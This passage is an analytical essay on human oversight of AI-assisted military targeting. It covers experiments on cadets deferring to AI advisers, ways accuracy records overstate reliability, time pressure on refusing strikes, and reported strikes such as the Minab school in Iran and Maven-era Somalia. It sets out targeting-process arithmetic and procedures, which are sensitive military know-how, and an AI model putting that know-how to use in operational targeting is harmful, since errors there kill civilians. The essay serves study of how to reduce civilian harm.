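Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, whereas an officer may work with the same system for a whole tour. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a study of 62 US military cadets who spent three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanlike robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with work such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

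At the end, each cadet had to decide how many soldiers and how many civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The fewest people would die overall if the civilians bore the losses. The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again.

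Thirty of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the overall shift was towards the recommendation. The robot was as influential as the human, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their answer after its advice, compared with 10 of 21 after the human's. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

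Few cadets said they were simply following the adviser. Most cited lives saved or the duty to protect civilians. If officers are similar, their written reasons for approving a target may sound independent even when the system's advice prompted them.

The study cannot show that three months of good service made the cadets more deferential. It had no comparison group of cadets who had just met the adviser, and its researchers acknowledge that the effect of the three months is unclear. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma had no correct answer, so nobody could say whether following the advice was a mistake.

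The study suggests that a long working relationship need not make people's deference permanent, since most of those who changed their views were ready to change back once they heard the other side. A headquarters could therefore present the best case against a strike alongside the recommendation. The researchers similarly propose that a system should show competing values together.

One cadet described the adviser as "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This distinction is sensible, because a system that has identified vehicles correctly for three months has earned trust in that task, but its record is little evidence that it estimates civilian harm accurately.

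### How a record can mislead

Even for a single task, a record may come mostly from easy cases. A system that made 900 identifications in open country with 99% accuracy and 100 in cities with 60% accuracy would have an overall record of 95%. If the fighting then moved until half the targets were in cities, accuracy would fall to about 80% without any change in the software. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a ship-navigation experiment, used an automated aid programmed to make more errors on harder problems because that pattern is realistic.

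A move to another theatre can cause the same trouble, because AI tends to fail in settings unlike its training data. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medicine, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. All three conditions could easily occur together in a targeting cell.

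An update can also make a system's old record obsolete, and users may not adjust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. Officers who learned to trust last year's version may trust a new one just as much before anyone has tested it in the field.

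Changing a setting can have the same effect as changing the software. The reported sample check of Lavender's selections, for example, would not have covered anyone the army added later by lowering the threshold.

A system's record is also unreliable when a force counts every unchecked recommendation as correct. If the force strikes 1,000 targets, investigates 200 and finds that 20 were mistakes, it could report 20 errors in 1,000, or 98% accuracy, even though accuracy was 90% among the strikes it investigated. The 90% figure may itself be too low for the system as a whole, since investigators may look mainly at strikes that drew complaints.

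A record based only on approved targets overstates the system's accuracy, because human reviewers have already removed some of its errors. With the 95% system and the officer described earlier, 1,000 recommendations produce 135 refusals and 865 approvals. Only 10 of the approvals are wrong, so 98.8% of approved targets are correct. A commander who took that figure as the system's own accuracy might decide that checking was unnecessary, and the error rate would return to 5%.

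A system can be right for the wrong reason. Gegoff and colleagues included missions in which the adviser miscalculated but still recommended the better vehicle, and counted those missions as unreliable. A targeting record based only on results would include such cases as successes. A system that correctly identifies a command post from a mistranslated message could identify a school as a target after the next mistranslation.

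### Error rates for each kind of case

People who want officers to keep using their judgment respond to the arithmetic by arguing that an officer can trust a system in some conditions and doubt it in others. If the force published the system's error rates by condition, such as terrain or type of target, officers could save their doubts for the cases where the system was weak.

The example with open country and cities shows how much separate accuracy figures could help. An officer who knows only the overall record of 95% should treat a doubt as a 30% chance of error. With separate figures, the officer should treat the same doubt as a 7.5% chance of error in open country and an 84% chance in a city. The officer may also be worse at checking recommendations in a city. But even an officer who caught only half the wrong recommendations there and doubted 30% of the right ones should treat a doubt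 as a 53% chance of error.

An analyst could also cite separate figures to a colonel, for example that the system is wrong about four city targets in ten. If the analyst's doubt proved mistaken, the figures might reduce the blame, just as mock jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were given error rates.

The evidence that people use such information well is limited. The West Point cadets did follow an extensively tested adviser more readily than one still in testing. In *Check the box!*, the hiring experiment in which stressing responsibility failed to increase checking, the researchers also made one group aware of system errors. In the first task, these participants opened one of the more detailed views about 22 times on average, compared with 12 in the control group. But individuals varied widely, and each group had only about 30 people.

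Telling people how sure the system is about each case may not help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants who saw the automation's confidence used its advice no more accurately than those who did not. The researchers note that graded alarms helped in some earlier experiments, where people had another task at the same time. An officer doing several tasks at once might therefore benefit more than these participants did.

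Estimating error rates for narrow conditions also takes a lot of data. A system that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases right in a row, so a force would need around 300 checked cases without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below 1%. Three kinds of terrain, four kinds of target and two software versions make 24 combinations, which would require around 7,200 checked cases. A campaign as large as the American one in Iran produces enough recommendations, but finding out which ones were right takes far longer. An enemy who learned where the system was weak would move there, so the force would have to share the figures only internally and update them often.

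### What a force would have to record

To work out when its officers should override a system, a force needs to know how often the system is wrong and how much its officers' doubts are worth. Ordinary targeting logs would supply only part of this. For each recommendation, the force would have to keep:

- the software version, its settings, the theatre and the type of target
- the system's advice, with strikes and warnings to hold fire counted separately
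- any doubt the officer had, and the fact behind it, even if the officer then approved the target
- what later turned out to be true, who established it and from what evidence, with "unknown" as a permitted answer

Reviewers should investigate a random sample of both approved and rejected targets, because complaints and obvious disasters give a distorted picture. They should also use sources that the system did not have. If they check its output against the same intercepted messages it used, they may accept its mistakes as correct.

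Officers' doubts would be the hardest item to collect, because an officer who records that a building may be a clinic and then approves the strike has created possible evidence of recklessness. Many would leave their doubts out of the record, and the force would conclude that they had no doubts.

Exercises that include some wrong recommendations could replace the invented 80% and 10% with real figures, if officers marked every target they doubted. With 100 wrong recommendations, the force could measure a detection rate of about 80% to within roughly 8 percentage points. Airport security services already test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A targeting cell should insert wrong recommendations only in training, because one that reached a live target list could get someone killed.

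The exercises could also test how quickly officers notice that a system has got worse. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* provides a model. In one of its experiments, participants classified ships with the help of automation that was right 90% or 60% of the time for the first 40 ships, and then 75% of the time, without being told of the change. If officers needed 50 bad recommendations to notice such a drop, the force could not rely on them to discover a faulty update and would have to monitor the error rate itself.

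## How much time there is to refuse or delay

A scene in The Cove gives an Australian commander ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The recommendation arrives at 02:47 and concerns one of seven targets on a list that a coalition headquarters has been working on since the previous shift. Taking legal advice and questioning the ally's staff would leave no time for another drone pass.

The article gives no reason for the ninety-second limit. The target may be about to drive away, and waiting would mean losing it. Or the headquarters may have set the limit to get through its list faster, in which case a superior could extend it. An officer who wants more time needs to know the reason, because only a limit set by the officer's own side can be negotiated.

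### What a delay is worth

An officer who doubts a target often does better to delay the strike than to reject it. Suppose the officer sees a 10% chance that the target is wrong, and thinks that hitting a wrong target does four times as much harm as losing a real one. Rejecting 100 such targets would avoid 40 units of harm by preventing 10 wrong strikes, but cause 90 units by losing 90 real targets. A quick check that catches 80% of the errors would avoid 32 units by preventing 8 wrong strikes, and would lose only the real targets that escape during the check. Delaying is therefore better than striking at once unless more than 32 of the 90 real targets, or about 36%, escape.

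More generally, let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *d* the share of errors the check catches, *k* the harm of a wrong strike divided by the harm of losing a real target, and *q* the chance that a real target escapes during the check. If the check never rejects a real target, delaying does less harm than striking at once when:

*q < p × d × k ÷ (1 − p)*

If the chance of error is 1%, the officer should wait only if the chance that the target will escape is below about 3%. But a building cannot escape, so even a small doubt can justify a check.

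The formula leaves out the other targets that wait while staff check one, any of which may get away or attack. It also leaves out the explanation the officer must give superiors. Unlike a rejected target, one on hold stays on the list, and superiors can keep asking about it until somebody decides.

### A thousand strikes in a day

One person approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, almost the same as the commander has in The Cove's scene. If that person held 5% of the targets for a 30-minute check each, the 50 checks would add 25 hours of work to an already full day. An approver who needed only 60 seconds per target would have just over seven hours left, enough for 14 such checks.

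In real headquarters, several people share the work. If ten people approved different targets at the same time, each would have more than 14 minutes per target, and the 50 checks would take two and a half hours of each person's day. An approver can also deal with other targets while a drone crew takes a second look at one, so the number of drones may limit how many targets can be checked. Six drones making half-hour passes could check all 50 targets in a little over four hours.

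Many targets also need little work on the day of the strike. Planners choose fixed sites such as bases and bridges months or years ahead, and the approver may only have to confirm that nothing has changed. A high daily total therefore does not prove that anyone rushed. But early preparation saves time only if the information is still correct when the strike takes place.

### Fifteen seconds or four

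*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested how military people decide when they have even less time. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were dilemmas, in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops.

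Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the rounds and 4 seconds in the other half. They did the task both with and without an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had read the scenario. After each decision they saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 60% of the dilemmas and 2% of the clearly wrong cases. The type of scenario is the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as changing these shares. They had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the share of attacks is a poor test of that because the effects could cancel out if the AI pushed some people towards attacking and others towards holding fire. The article does not report how often participants followed the advice or how often it was wrong.

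Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice (an average rating of 69, compared with 75 without it) and when they had 4 seconds to decide (71, compared with 73 with the longer limit). In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered the rating from 74 to 70. An officer who feels less responsible may be less inclined to ask for more time, but participants in the experiment had no way to ask. If time ran out, the next scenario began.

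Salatino and colleagues also describe two civilian experiments more directly relevant to refusal. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure harmed performance with or without automated advice, and participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and those with less time caught fewer of the automation's errors. These results suggest that shortening an already short limit makes bad advice harder to catch. They are weaker evidence about the effect of extending ninety seconds to ten minutes, which could give an officer time to phone someone who knows the area.

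### The 2026 campaign against Iran

A thousand targets in a day is realistic. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the joint American and Israeli attack hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American forces alone had struck 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day, an average of about 460 a day. O'Connor puts the total at one month at 13,000, an average of about 430 a day.

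It is less clear how much of this work the software did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other programs to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The published totals do not show how many targets the software proposed, how many people handled approvals or how many recommendations they turned down. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, but gave no figure.

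### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180, most of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

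The evidence that the United States carried out the strike on the Minab school in Iran is strong. Just Security reports that fragments matched a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war, and that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces likely responsible. The inquiry blamed outdated coding of the target, and satellite images support this explanation. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that recent images clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Anyone who had compared the target file with a recent image would probably have spotted the mistake within minutes.

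It is less certain how the error got past the people who could have caught it. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. Short of time, analysts first updated the mobile targets that posed the most immediate threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many less urgent entries, including the school, were still out of date when the war began.

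According to Harici's account, a senior officer could have stopped the strike. Targets needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list, so that officer could have left out every entry with a warning until someone had checked it. Analysts had less power because their superiors already knew about the warnings and wanted the lists quickly.

None of these accounts describes an officer who refused to approve the school or asked for more time. The closest thing to an objection was an analyst's comment, revealed during the investigation, that nobody acted on. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Pentagon had received a warning about the inaccurate data before the strike. According to CNN's sources, a surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database.

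A warning that data are out of date is, in effect, advice not to strike. If the sources are right, commanders overrode that advice and struck. Minab would then be evidence of how easily officers can dismiss a warning, but not much evidence of how hard it is to reject a recommended target.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's role. In March, American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and pointed to human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had listed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg article, reports that the system was doing work that had once taken analysts hours. The later account draws on a fuller investigation, but it comes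 from unnamed officials describing an unpublished document.

The Pentagon has been slow to finish and publish that document:

- April: an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version, which the command then held on to, according to Egypt Independent.
- May: Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
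- July: leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).
- October: Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would stay closed until after the elections of 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story that Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays.

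The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, O'Connor reports.

### Whether speed or the process was at fault

Feldstein thinks AI makes mistakes like Minab more likely because forces use it mainly to produce as many targets as possible. Reviewers then have too little time to judge each target, and a single design flaw can affect many strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that if AI merely copies the way people already work, it can make the same error faster.

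Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the fault in the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. Crootof, a law professor, points out that American forces misidentified targets in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021 because operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but under Hegseth it eliminated their positions. (Another of her examples is weaker, because her claim that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes mislabelled the airliner conflicts with the official investigation.)

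The public evidence about Minab mostly supports Crootof. Old data, dismissed warnings and too few staff could have led to the same strike without AI. But her argument is compatible with Feldstein's, since she accepts that AI can spread the effects of bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale". Faster software probably also let leaders demand more targets than the remaining analysts could check. Slowing the software might have given someone time to correct the school's entry, though it would not have corrected the entry by itself.

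### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

An older campaign offers a rough comparison of strikes before and after AI arrived. The monitoring group Airwars published an analysis of Somalia by Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, where American forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

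| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest are due to more deaths per strike.

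The figures cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking officers in the chain of command approve strikes, which can save time by removing people who might have objected. The number of strikes that used AI remains classified. Palantir told the researchers that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm. The totals also don't include how long anyone had to decide, so they are only weak evidence on whether faster targeting left officers less time to refuse.

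### When the enemy sets the deadline

Supporters of faster targeting argue that the enemy will not wait. This is clearly true in missile defence. A cruise missile that flies at 250 metres a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives two minutes later, and a crew that pauses to ask for advice may lose the ship.

Even there, a commander can make some decisions in advance. Before entering dangerous waters, a captain can set the distance at which the crew must fire and list the checks to make before a contact gets that close, such as comparing it with airline timetables. The crew then needs no permission to use all the time until that point. The captain can also decide when to switch off an automatic firing mode, for example near a busy civilian air route.

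With a fleeting target, such as a vehicle about to leave, officers must decide before it gets away, but the consequences of waiting too long vary. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, Shabibi reports, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim. Waiting was risky because an unidentified vehicle near a raid could be bringing fighters. If the same vehicle had been on an empty road, far from any troops, waiting might only have let a target escape.

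A commander could therefore tell crews beforehand which fleeting targets they may let escape. The commander might allow one two-minute hold when no friendly troops are in danger, and state that nobody will have to justify an escape during that time. Malle's drone-pilot experiment suggests that such explicit permission could reduce the blame for holding back. The hold would also give an officer time to check a new fact that might trigger the legal duty to suspend the attack.

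For planned strikes on fixed sites, the attacker usually sets the deadline. There can be good reasons to hurry, since surprise matters on the first day and people may leave a base once the bombing starts. Analysts preparing for the Iran campaign were probably right to update the mobile missile launchers first, but commanders did not have to put unchecked buildings on the same list. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". The campaign had run short of targets, so postponing the doubtful ones by a few days would probably have done it little harm.

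The checks need not take long. At ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 fixed targets with recent images would take 20 analysts a little over eight hours. A force could set up its database to keep any target off the strike list until someone had confirmed it against an image less than, say, 30 days old. Commanders could still waive the rule, but only by signing for each target separately. If each waiver took two minutes, waiving the check for 500 targets would take almost 17 hours, so the commander would have good reason to let the analysts check the targets instead.

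The Cove's article proposes a framework that could include such rules. The framework is a matrix of five targeting phases, three speeds (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI, with a procedure for each of the 45 combinations. The article leaves the armed forces to write the procedures, which could usefully state the longest delay an officer may impose without asking anyone.

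Headquarters would also have to plan for those delays. If planners expect 1,000 strikes in a day and allow for 50 half-hour checks, they can assign drones and analysts to the checks beforehand, and an officer who delays a strike uses time already set aside. If they allow for no checks, even the first delay puts the operation behind schedule.
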